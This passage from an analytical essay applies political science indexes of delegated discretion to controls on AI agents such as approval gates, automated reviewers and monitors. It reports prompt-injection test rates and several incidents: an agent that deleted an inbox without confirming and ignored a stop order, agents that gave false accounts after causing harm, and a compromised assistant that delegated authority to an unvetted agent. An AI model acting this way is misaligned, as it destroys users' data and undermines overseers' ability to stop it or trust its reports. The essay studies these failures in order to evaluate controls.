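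Automated review can also work when it has a better record of events. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which traces where each file came from, detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When the software blocked whatever the monitor flagged or could not verify, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 percent to 5.0 percent.

The size of a control's effect depends on what the agent would have done without it. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times, in which an agent encountered hostile text meant to redirect it. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent even with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access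 and 5.83 percent with automated review. In this test the control changed more outcomes in Codex, even though the Claude deployments were safer. Judging controls by the final success rate alone would therefore credit auto mode with resistance that came from the models.

Counts of blocked actions are also misleading because they include false alarms. Anthropic reports that the reviewer refused an action in about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. In Anthropic's earlier test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of containing a refusal. False alarms alone could therefore produce the Gusto figure, and the only way to tell whether the refused actions were harmful is to examine them.

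Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Auto mode's percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if it prevented no harm. The tester study is better evidence because both reviewers judged the same commands.

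A refusal changes the outcome only if the agent doesn't achieve the same result by another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* asks what "deny" means when an agent can look for an alternative. Anthropic describes three internal cases in which Claude responded to a refusal by finding a safer way or asking the user. The reviewer had stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site, from shutting down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and from creating an account with full administrative rights when the user had asked for read-only access to billing. Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose these cases, so they show that the control can work but not how often it does.

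### Interruption, reports and recovery

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance than new users but interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or someone stops it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but in a different way. The Decoder was more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant far more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

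Users' reasons for interrupting favour the sceptical reading. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, at 32 percent, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in the next, at 17 percent, they found Claude slow or excessive. Spotting a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, though some corrections may have been prompted by one. The power to interrupt clearly changes what the agent does, but it mostly makes the work better or faster.

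Claude's own questions may matter more than people's interruptions, since on complex tasks it stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. The coding sheet does not count these voluntary questions, so an agent in a deployment coded "no" for consultation may still consult its principal often.

The best evidence on what happens after an agent acts comes from a collection of failures. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. Among the reports of harm or attack that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent and gave a false account in another 11 percent. Summaries written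 by the agent are therefore least reliable after something has gone wrong, which is when the principal most needs them.

In the public reports of harm that Zhong and colleagues counted, where it was clear how far the harm could be undone, 40 percent of it was at least partly permanent, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent was easy to undo. People are more likely to complain about a loss they can't repair. Two other sources give different figures because they count different things. Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent of actions by agents on its public API appear irreversible, but it had Claude rate nearly a million actions, including a great many harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels put more than half of the tools that change something in the irreversible class, but they count every tool, however rarely anyone uses it. For the furniture maker, the relevant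 figure is the share of its own agent's payments that it could get back.

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that keeps an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. In eight of eleven tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to serve its goal, but the user could still reject them because they were provisional. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before and made fewer requests to the user. This is good evidence that an enforced right to reject changes can work for files, though it would not help with a leaked password.

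Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's own reports that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Software filters and summarises the candidates before people see them. Even if the 50 are well chosen, the reviewers are unlikely to see a kind of misconduct that the monitors overlook, so their reading adds little independent protection against those omissions.

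### Which controls failed in reported incidents

Yan opens with an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. The approval requirement and the stop order were both instructed controls, and neither bound the agent. An enforced gate on deletion would have kept the messages in place until she approved their removal.

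A second incident concerns the choice of sub-agents. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an account of an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, in which the compromised assistant passed the developer's authority to a separate agent that the developer had "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to". Whatever limits existed on paper, none required the developer's consent in practice. Requiring approval for the assistant's own edits would not have addressed this, which supports keeping limits on sub-agents as a separate category.

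Anthropic's internal log contains milder examples in which the control was only an assumption about what the user meant. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a project, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In Anthropic's view, the agents were overeager and took initiative the user had not intended.

These cases suggest that instructions fail and software holds, but Zhong and colleagues' larger collection shows that enforced controls fail as well:

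| Contributing cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| The software's guardrails did not prevent the action | 147 |
| Fixed permissions were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The model did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| The approval prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |

A report can have several causes, so the numbers add up to more than 290. They also don't show which controls are least reliable, because all six coding agents that the researchers compared have some kind of guardrail, so there is nearly always one that could fail, while only some users write a relevant instruction. Comparing failure rates would also require knowing how often each control stopped a dangerous action, and people seldom post publicly about a deletion that the software prevented.

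The reports are more informative about how each kind of control fails. In 38 of the 56 cases of unfollowed instructions, the model failed to follow an instruction that was still in its working memory. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of working memory during a long session, and some reports involve both problems. A model that follows instructions more reliably would help with the first problem but not the second. Enforced controls often failed because they checked a command's wording rather than its effect on files, so coders should check how much an enforced control covers.

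In the 80 incident reports with automatic approval, many users had turned off an approval gate because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. Strict permissions can also lead users to turn off a control. One user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. A control that interrupts legitimate work too often may bind less than a looser one that people leave on.

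### Controls that nobody uses

The statutory record has a similar gap between what a law contains and what agencies do. Epstein and O'Halloran's figure of 55 percent for reporting requirements counts laws that require reports, whether or not any reports arrived. Their finding that divided government goes with less discretion shows that legislators act as if procedures matter, but not that procedures change what agencies decide.

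The number of times a control is used can be a poor measure of how far it binds, as the power to annul regulations shows. After the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, Congress passed the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Under the Act, Congress can annul a rule if both chambers pass a resolution and the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Congress used the Act once in its first twenty years, in 2001, against a rule on workplace ergonomics. In 2017 and 2018 it annulled sixteen rules, most of which the previous administration had finished in its final months.

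A President will seldom sign a resolution against a rule that his own administration wanted, so the power is mainly useful just after the White House changes parties. That timing explains its renewed use better than a sudden rise in agency misbehavior in 2016, which did not happen. The long period of disuse is consistent with either an idle control or one that made agencies more careful about rules they expected to finish late in a presidency. Weingast and Moran identified the same ambiguity in congressional oversight generally.

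The furniture maker has the same difficulty with a manager who approves all 360 payments in a year. If her catch rate is 13.6 percent, like that of Anthropic's testers, there is about a 5 percent chance that she would approve all of twenty forged invoices (0.864 to the power of 20). If it is 75.8 percent, like that of the people using Hossain and colleagues' best screen, there is about a 6 percent chance that she would approve both of two forged invoices. A year without refusals is therefore reasonable evidence against more than twenty forgeries at the lower rate and against more than two at the higher rate, but the record does not show what her catch rate is.

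The firm can measure that rate by copying Anthropic's method. It could occasionally show the manager a forged invoice, which the software would not pay even if she approved it, and record her decision. It would have to keep the forgeries rare so that she does not start to expect them, and repeat the test because her habits change. In Azevedo's model, evidence about an agent becomes less relevant over time, and the same presumably applies to evidence about the person who checks the agent.

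Such a test measures whether the manager catches bad payments, but not whether the approval step deters them. The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues have the same limit, because the researchers wrote the agent's requests in advance, so the agent could not respond to supervision. Deterrence also works differently on different people and systems. A fraudster who knows that the firm checks new bank details may choose another victim. The invoice agent has no career to protect, but a description of the approval step in its instructions could still change which payments it proposes. It might compare the invoices more carefully or leave the checking to the manager.

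The furniture maker can give two copies of its agent the same few hundred past invoices in a test environment, tell only one that a manager will approve large payments, and count the bad payments each proposes. This comes close to running the same agency with and without a veto, which Congress cannot do.

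## How much each control should count

The discretion index deducts one fourteenth of the delegated authority for each category present, whether that category is a manager's approval of every payment or a monthly activity log. If the furniture maker measures how many bad payments its approval step stops, the index cannot take the result into account.

### The case for equal weights

Epstein and O'Halloran justified equal weights with a factor analysis of their 257 laws. Factor analysis looks for hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain a table of correlations. For example, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry too, and mathematical ability could explain both. Here the laws are like the pupils, and the yes-or-no answers for the fourteen categories are like their exam marks. With one factor, a category's loading is its correlation with that factor. All fourteen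 categories load on the same factor, at between 0.26 and 0.54. This is the argument for treating them as signs of one thing, how tightly Congress controls an agency, and adding them up.

The positive loadings support adding the categories together. If laws with public hearings had tended to lack reporting duties, a total of the two would mean little. But the factor explains only about 15 percent of the variation between laws, calculated from the average of the reported uniqueness values, which are the shares left unexplained. For each category, the share explained is the square of its loading. This share ranges from 7 to 29 percent.

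That figure is probably too pessimistic, because yes-or-no answers with very different frequencies cannot correlate strongly. Direct oversight appears in 7 percent of the laws and rulemaking requirements in 79 percent. Even if every law with direct oversight also had rulemaking requirements, the correlation would be only about 0.14.

Epstein and O'Halloran also report a test of one factor against more than one, and the result is statistically significant. This normally counts against a single factor, since it means one factor doesn't reproduce the correlations well enough. The result isn't decisive here, because the standard test assumes normally distributed variables, not yes-or-no answers, and in a large enough sample it will reject a model for small errors. Still, the result doesn't support the one-factor reading.

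Even if a single factor fit the data perfectly, the categories would not necessarily deserve equal weights. The usual formula for estimating a factor from standardised answers gives each category a weight proportional to λ/(1 − λ²), where λ is its loading. A category with a loading of 0.54 would then count 2.7 times as much as one with 0.26. In practice, these weights change the total little. If seven categories loaded at 0.26 and seven at 0.50, the equally weighted and factor-weighted totals would correlate at about 0.98.

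The larger difficulty is that loadings show which constraints appear together, not how strictly each one limits behavior. Buildings with fire extinguishers also tend to have exit signs, so both would load on a fire safety factor, but only the extinguishers can put out a fire.

A better argument for equal weights comes from the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, whom Hanretty and Koop cite in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*. He holds that equal weighting is the only defensible choice when nobody knows how much each component contributes. Hanretty and Koop reply that equal weights can still be arbitrary, because they depend on how the components are grouped. On the list of fourteen, approval by Congress and approval by the executive are separate categories, so a law with both gets two deductions. If the list had combined them and divided reporting into logs, summaries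 and alerts, reporting could have led to three deductions and approval to only one.

### An agent that needs approval for everything

Two invented payment agents each have a delegation ratio of 0.40. The gated agent needs the manager's approval for every action and has no other constraints. The ungated agent pays without approval but has six light duties. It keeps an activity log, runs a format check before each payment, asks for advice on unusual invoices, gives suppliers an address for appeals, has a yearly outside audit, and owes suppliers a fixed sum when it pays late.

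The gated agent has controls in one of the 14 categories, so its discretion index is 0.40 × 13/14, or 0.37. The ungated agent has controls in six, so its index is 0.40 × 8/14, or 0.23. The gated agent therefore scores higher on discretion, even though it can do nothing without a person's consent and the ungated agent can empty the account overnight.

Unequal weights can reverse the order. With a weight wⱼ for each category j, the constraint ratio becomes the total weight of the categories present divided by the total weight of all fourteen:

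f = (sum of wⱼ over categories present) / (sum of all wⱼ)

If approval has weight w and the other thirteen categories keep a weight of 1, f is w/(13 + w) for the gated agent and 6/(13 + w) for the ungated one. The gated agent therefore scores lower only if approval weighs more than 6.

A drawback of this formula is that raising one weight reduces what all the others deduct. Suppose the firm believes that approval removes 80 percent of the agent's discretion. For the gated agent's f to equal 0.8, w has to be 52. The ungated agent's six duties then deduct only 6/65, or 9 percent, though the firm has learned nothing about those duties.

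### Weights from patterns in the data

Item response models estimate weights from the data. Their best-known use is in exams, where some questions distinguish strong candidates from weak ones better than others do. Hanretty and Koop applied one to 175 regulatory agencies around the world, with agencies as the candidates, legal provisions as the questions and formal independence from politicians as the ability. For agency i and provision j, the model is

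x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the agency's independence, αⱼ sets the general level of the answers, and εᵢⱼ is random error. The coefficient βⱼ, called discrimination, works like a weight. It is large when the provision separates independent agencies from dependent ones. The observed answer moves up a category each time x* passes a threshold.

The thresholds would be useful for agents. With them, the distances between the levels of an answer are estimated from the data, so a coder could enter "no approval", "approval above 5,000 euros" and "approval of everything" without assuming equal steps between them. Hanretty and Koop also argue that when a law doesn't mention a point, it is better to treat the omission as missing data than as a sign of low independence. A coding sheet that separates "no" from "not found" already allows this.

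The discrimination values are less helpful as weights for controls. In Hanretty and Koop's data, agencies with heavier duties to report to the legislature had more formal independence. In *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, Selin (2013) applied a related model to 50 structural features of 321 American agencies and bureaus. Selin similarly found that agencies that must get outside approval before carrying out a policy tended to be more independent in other respects. The paper suggests that Congress uses such tools to get information about agencies that are otherwise independent.

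Anyone who used these estimates as weights would conclude that an approval requirement increases an agency's freedom. The same could easily happen with AI agents. If firms add logs and gates mainly to their most autonomous agents, the statistical model will associate those controls with autonomy. Hanretty and Koop dropped the reporting item because it did not help them measure independence. That was reasonable for their purpose, but dropping reporting from a list of AI controls for the same reason would remove it where principals rely on it most.

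These models also cast doubt on using a single scale. Selin estimates two dimensions, limits on who may run an agency and limits on political review of its decisions, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The Federal Reserve's board scores 1.87 on the first and 3.82 on the second, so no single figure would describe it well. The political scientist Ulrich Sieberer divides the powers of parliaments into three kinds: direct influence on policy, selection of office-holders beforehand, and control of the cabinet afterwards. He supports this division with a factor analysis of 15 Western European parliaments.

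A coder can keep some of this information without any model by reporting the constraint ratio separately for each group of categories. With GitHub's default settings, Copilot cloud agent has three of the five categories that apply before an action, none of the four that fix limits in advance, and two of the five that apply afterwards. The total of 5/14 does not show that the second group is empty.

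A simpler way to set weights is to count indicators. *Joint bodies in the European Union's international agreements* (Gastinger and Dür, 2021) examines how much discretion the European Commission has in the committees that put such agreements into practice. According to Franchino and colleagues, Gastinger and Dür identified five dimensions of that discretion and weighted each indicator by how often it appears in the index. In the simplest version of such a scheme, wⱼ = nⱼ/N, where nⱼ is the number of times indicator j appears and N is the total for all indicators.

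The payment agents' controls could be weighted by the share of American laws that contain each category. Rulemaking requirements would then have a weight of 79 and approval by Congress a weight of 12. This raises the gated agent's index to 0.39 and lowers the ungated agent's to 0.21, so the gap widens in the wrong direction. One could also argue that legislators save their strongest tools for rare occasions, and weight each category by one divided by its share. The gated agent's index is still higher under that scheme, at 0.35 compared with 0.23. The coder can't use the counts to choose between the two schemes, because how often a category appears in laws doesn't show how strong a constraint it is.

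### Asking experts

Experts can consider things that checklists don't record, such as whether a rule can be enforced effectively. In *Where Is Presidential Power?*, Lowande and Shipan (2021) used scholars' judgements to measure how much discretion American presidents have in 54 policy areas. Each expert saw twenty random pairs of areas and chose the one in each pair where the president has more discretion, because comparing two areas is easier than placing each on a scale. A random utility model, which treats each choice as a noisy comparison of two hidden values, converted the choices into estimates on a common scale, with margins of uncertainty.

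The resulting scale passed two plausibility checks. Presidents scored higher on discretion in foreign policy than in domestic policy, as theory predicts, and they acted alone more often in areas where the experts thought they had more discretion.

Fourteen categories make 91 pairs, so ten experts with twenty pairs each would judge every pair about twice. In the simplest model of this kind, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an expert picks category i over category j is

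P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If the experts pick approval over any light duty nine times out of ten, approval has a weight of 9, and the indexes become 0.24 for the gated agent and 0.29 for the ungated one. If they pick it eight times out of ten, its weight is 4, and the indexes are 0.31 and 0.26, which leaves the order unchanged. With ten answers for each pair, one expert's change of mind could decide which agent counts as freer.

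The weights are also hard to interpret, because the model infers the size of a difference from how consistently people notice it. If every expert agreed that approval is slightly stronger than consultation, the estimated weight of approval would have no upper limit, although the real difference might be small. The scale is only relative, so it can place reporting below approval but can't show whether reporting removes 5 percent of the agent's discretion or none. The firm would need at least one measured effect to anchor the scale.

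The question put to experts has to describe the control exactly, or one expert will imagine a careful manager and another a tired one. It must also specify whose discretion they are rating. Lowande and Shipan note that oversight provisions can strengthen a president's hold over agencies, even though existing measures count them as reducing discretion. Similarly, a reviewer model supplied by the vendor takes choices away from the furniture maker's agent, but gives some of them to the vendor rather than the firm.

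Experts can also share a mistake. Before Anthropic's study with paid testers found that approval had a catch rate of 13.6 percent, a panel might well have given it much more weight than that rate justifies.

### Weights from measured effects

The most direct method is to measure what each control removes. Let eⱼ be the share of the agent's remaining discretion that control j takes away. Then

d = r × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

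If approval removes 80 percent, the gated agent's index is 0.40 × 0.2, or 0.08. If each of the six light duties removes 5 percent, the ungated agent keeps 0.95⁶, or 73.5 percent, and its index is 0.29. The gated agent now has the lower index, which matches intuition. Improving the estimate for one control does not change the others' deductions, and d is still between zero and r as long as every e is between zero and one. Applying this product form to AI agents is a new proposal.

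It needs a working definition of e, because "share of discretion" can mean two things. Formally, approval of everything removes all of the agent's final authority, since the manager may refuse whatever she likes. In practice it removes only what she does refuse or what the agent no longer proposes. For a firm worried about losses, a useful version is the share of unwanted outcomes that the control prevents. To estimate it, the furniture maker runs the agent on the same past invoices with and without the control and counts the bad payments that would have gone out:

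e = 1 − (bad payments with the control) / (bad payments without it)

Counting outcomes instead of refusals also captures the effect of any change in the agent's proposals. If a known approval step made the agent careless and more bad payments got through, e would be negative.

The answer for the two agents depends heavily on the manager. With the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, e is 0.136 and the gated agent's index is 0.35, above the ungated agent's 0.29. With the rate for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, e is 0.758 and the gated agent's index is 0.10. The two agents' indexes are equal when e is 0.265, the amount the six duties remove together.

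| Way of weighting | Gated agent | Ungated agent | Higher index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.23 | Gated |
| Share of laws with the category | 0.39 | 0.21 | Gated |
| One divided by that share | 0.35 | 0.23 | Gated |
| Experts, approval weighs 9 | 0.24 | 0.29 | Ungated |
| Product form, approval removes 80% | 0.08 | 0.29 | Ungated |
| Product form, approval removes 13.6% | 0.35 | 0.29 | Gated |

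With equal weights (top row), the gated agent scores higher whoever the manager is. In the product form (bottom row), it scores higher only because this manager misses most of what she should stop. The firm can check how much she misses, and a better screen would change the result.

Small effects are hard to measure. Suppose the test contains 40 bad payments. If approval stops 32 of them, the estimate for e is 0.8, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.65 to 0.90. If a log leads someone to stop two, the estimate is 0.05, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.17. Multiplying six such estimates widens the uncertainty, because six duties at the lower end leave 92 percent of the discretion in place and six at the upper end leave 34 percent. The firm would do better to test all six duties together, since the agent would work under all of them at once.

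### Controls that overlap or depend on each other

Multiplication assumes that each control stops the same share of whatever the others let through. Two reviewers who each stop half of the bad payments would then together let a quarter through. But half would get through if both reviewers catch the same payments, and none would if each catches exactly what the other misses. Both values of e are 0.5 in all three cases, so e alone does not determine what share of bad payments gets through.

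In Anthropic's tester study, the testers and Claude Code's automated reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers missed 910 and the reviewer missed 116. If their misses had been unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both. The published counts imply that 110 did, so multiplying the two miss rates gives nearly the right result here.

On their own, the testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, but they stopped only six of the 116 that the reviewer let through, or about 5 percent. A firm that already uses the reviewer should therefore give human approval an e of roughly 0.05, if its staff behave like the testers. Even this is an extrapolation, since the testers did not know that anything had filtered the commands. Staff who know might read less carefully, or more carefully because they see fewer prompts.

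Other controls work only in combination. A cancellation right is useless if the manager never learns that a payment is waiting, and a log by itself stops nothing. If the firm tests each alone, it will measure an e of zero for both, and the product form will predict that the pair removes nothing. But with both in place, the manager reads the log at noon and cancels half of the bad payments. The simplest remedy is to code the pair as one control with an e of 0.5. The checklist would still record two categories, since the firm might later lose one of the controls.

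Adding one control can also remove another. Human approval can end the legal right to contest an automated decision, so when an approval gate is added, the coder may have to remove the deduction for appeals.

Fourteen categories allow 16,384 combinations, which is too many to test. Most of the interactions worth testing are easy to guess, because they involve controls that depend on the same person, model or piece of information. For example, two approvals by one tired manager overlap almost completely, whereas a bank's transfer limit and a supplier's complaint share few causes of failure.

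### Weights that change with the stakes

So far, each control has had one weight for the whole deployment. Suppose each agent has ten capability items, four of which leave it a choice: paying into new accounts, paying known suppliers, writing to suppliers and updating the price list. The firm can afford one approval gate, which removes 80 percent of the discretion in the item it covers. The index, which averages over the ten items, falls from 0.40 to 0.32 whichever of the four items the gate covers.

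The firm should care a great deal about which items a control applies to. Let vₖ be item k's share of the money the agent could lose, and eⱼₖ the effect of control j on item k. Each item's remaining share is vₖ multiplied by (1 − eⱼₖ) for every control on that item. The sum of these shares over the items that leave the agent a choice is the share of the possible loss that remains.

| Item | Share of possible loss | Loss remaining if the gate is here |
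|---|---|---|
| Pay into new accounts | 70% | 44% |
| Pay known suppliers | 20% | 84% |
| Write to suppliers | 8% | 94% |
| Update the price list | 2% | 98% |

If every item instead has a share of one tenth, and each control affects them all equally, the calculation gives the product form again. With stakes included, the result measures exposure to loss and is no longer comparable with the index for statutes, so it needs its own name. The shares are also partly a matter of judgement. An insulting letter to the largest supplier might cost more than a duplicate payment, but the amount wouldn't appear on an invoice.

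Stakes and reliability can also change from one decision to the next. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the degree of delegation itself as something to adjust over time. The organisation acts on a mixture of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process:

u(executed) = α × u(AI) + (1 − α) × u(reference)

The weight α lies between zero and one and depends on the evidence about current conditions, the AI's past reliability and a measure of risk that includes the consequences of a mistake. Dixon keeps the AI's stated confidence separate from trust, because a system can report high confidence and still be wrong.

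In simulations, Dixon compared this adaptive policy with five simpler ones, such as a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. By the paper's own measure of success, the adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or of high quality. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly falls back on the reference process did better. The evidence comes from simulations and a replay of historical market data.

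A fund can mix two recommendations about an investment by buying 60 percent of the amount the AI proposes, but the furniture maker can't accept 60 percent of a supplier's new bank details. The nearest equivalent for its agent is a threshold that changes, so that the manager must approve payments above 5,000 euros in an ordinary month and above 500 euros after the agent has misread several invoices. A coder who returns after such a change should find the same category present but record a new threshold, date and estimate of e.

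### Whether a ranking survives other weights

A coder can rank some pairs of agents without choosing weights. If two agents have the same delegation ratio, and one has all of the other's controls plus a spending cap, the agent with the cap has less discretion under any set of positive weights. This holds even if the coder doesn't know how strict the cap is, as long as the shared controls are equally strict in both deployments. When each agent has a control the other lacks, the coder can report how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking.

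For the gated and ungated agents, that point is a weight of 6 for approval. The ranking of the two statutes from the worked examples is harder to reverse. The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 has seven categories and an index of 0.20, while the budget act of 1990 has twelve and an index of 0.02. A reversal is easiest if the trade act contains both of the categories that the budget act lacks. Even then, each of those two would have to weigh nearly nine times as much as each of the other categories for the budget act to score higher.

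Another common check draws weights at random many times and counts how often the ranking stays the same. This can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. If every set of fourteen weights adding up to one is equally likely, approval outweighs the ungated agent's six duties combined in only one draw out of 64. The gated agent would therefore keep the higher index more than 98 percent of the time, and a report could call the ranking robust. But this method assumes that a manager's approval and an appeals address are equally likely to be the stronger control. Anyone with reason to think one is stronger should draw weights from a range that reflects that.

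A high correlation between two versions of an index can also mislead. Selin's estimates under different assumptions about how the model should treat particular features correlate at more than 0.95, which is reassuring about the overall picture but doesn't show that every conclusion survives a change of weights. Gilardi found that agency independence first rises and then falls as changes of government become more likely. The coefficients for that curve were 1.49 and −1.89, both significant. When Hanretty and Koop recalculated his independence index from his raw data with new weights and repeated his regression, the coefficients were 0.21 and 0.51, and neither was significant. In a simpler model, independence just rose with the risk of replacement. A researcher who reports that gated agents cause fewer losses should therefore rerun that result with other weights, as well as compare the two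 indexes.

Hanretty and Koop's version of the index also correlated slightly better with how independently the agencies behaved in practice, at 0.34 compared with 0.23. With only sixteen agencies, neither correlation was significant, so this is little evidence that the new weights are right.

Franchino and colleagues accept that some constraints restrict an executive more than others, but they think weighting them is far from simple. They also find that wrong weights are equally harmful to their two measures, the constraint ratio and constraint frequency, so a coder can't avoid the problem by switching from the first to the second.

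Coding errors can matter more than any choice of weights. Bolton and Thrower found that the Senate committee, in its report on the 1961 inter-American appropriation, asked for reports on the loans every six months. That law is one of the two with an index of 1.00, and counting the reporting duty would lower its index to 0.93. Bolton and Thrower also argue that the coders were wrong to score the Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 as delegating nothing, given the budget director's power over vacancies. No system of weights could correct that score, because the formula multiplies everything by r, which was zero.

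In the product form, the coder can replace each e with a range. Suppose approval removes between 13.6 and 75.8 percent of the gated agent's discretion, as the two experiments suggest, and each light duty removes between 0 and 10 percent. The gated agent's index then lies between 0.10 and 0.35, and the ungated agent's between 0.21 and 0.40. The ranges overlap, so nobody can tell from this evidence which agent has less discretion. Testing the manager is the quickest way to narrow them, since her catch rate accounts for the wider range. If she stops more than 47 percent of the bad payments, the gated agent has the lower index even if each of the ungated agent's six duties removes the full 10 percent.
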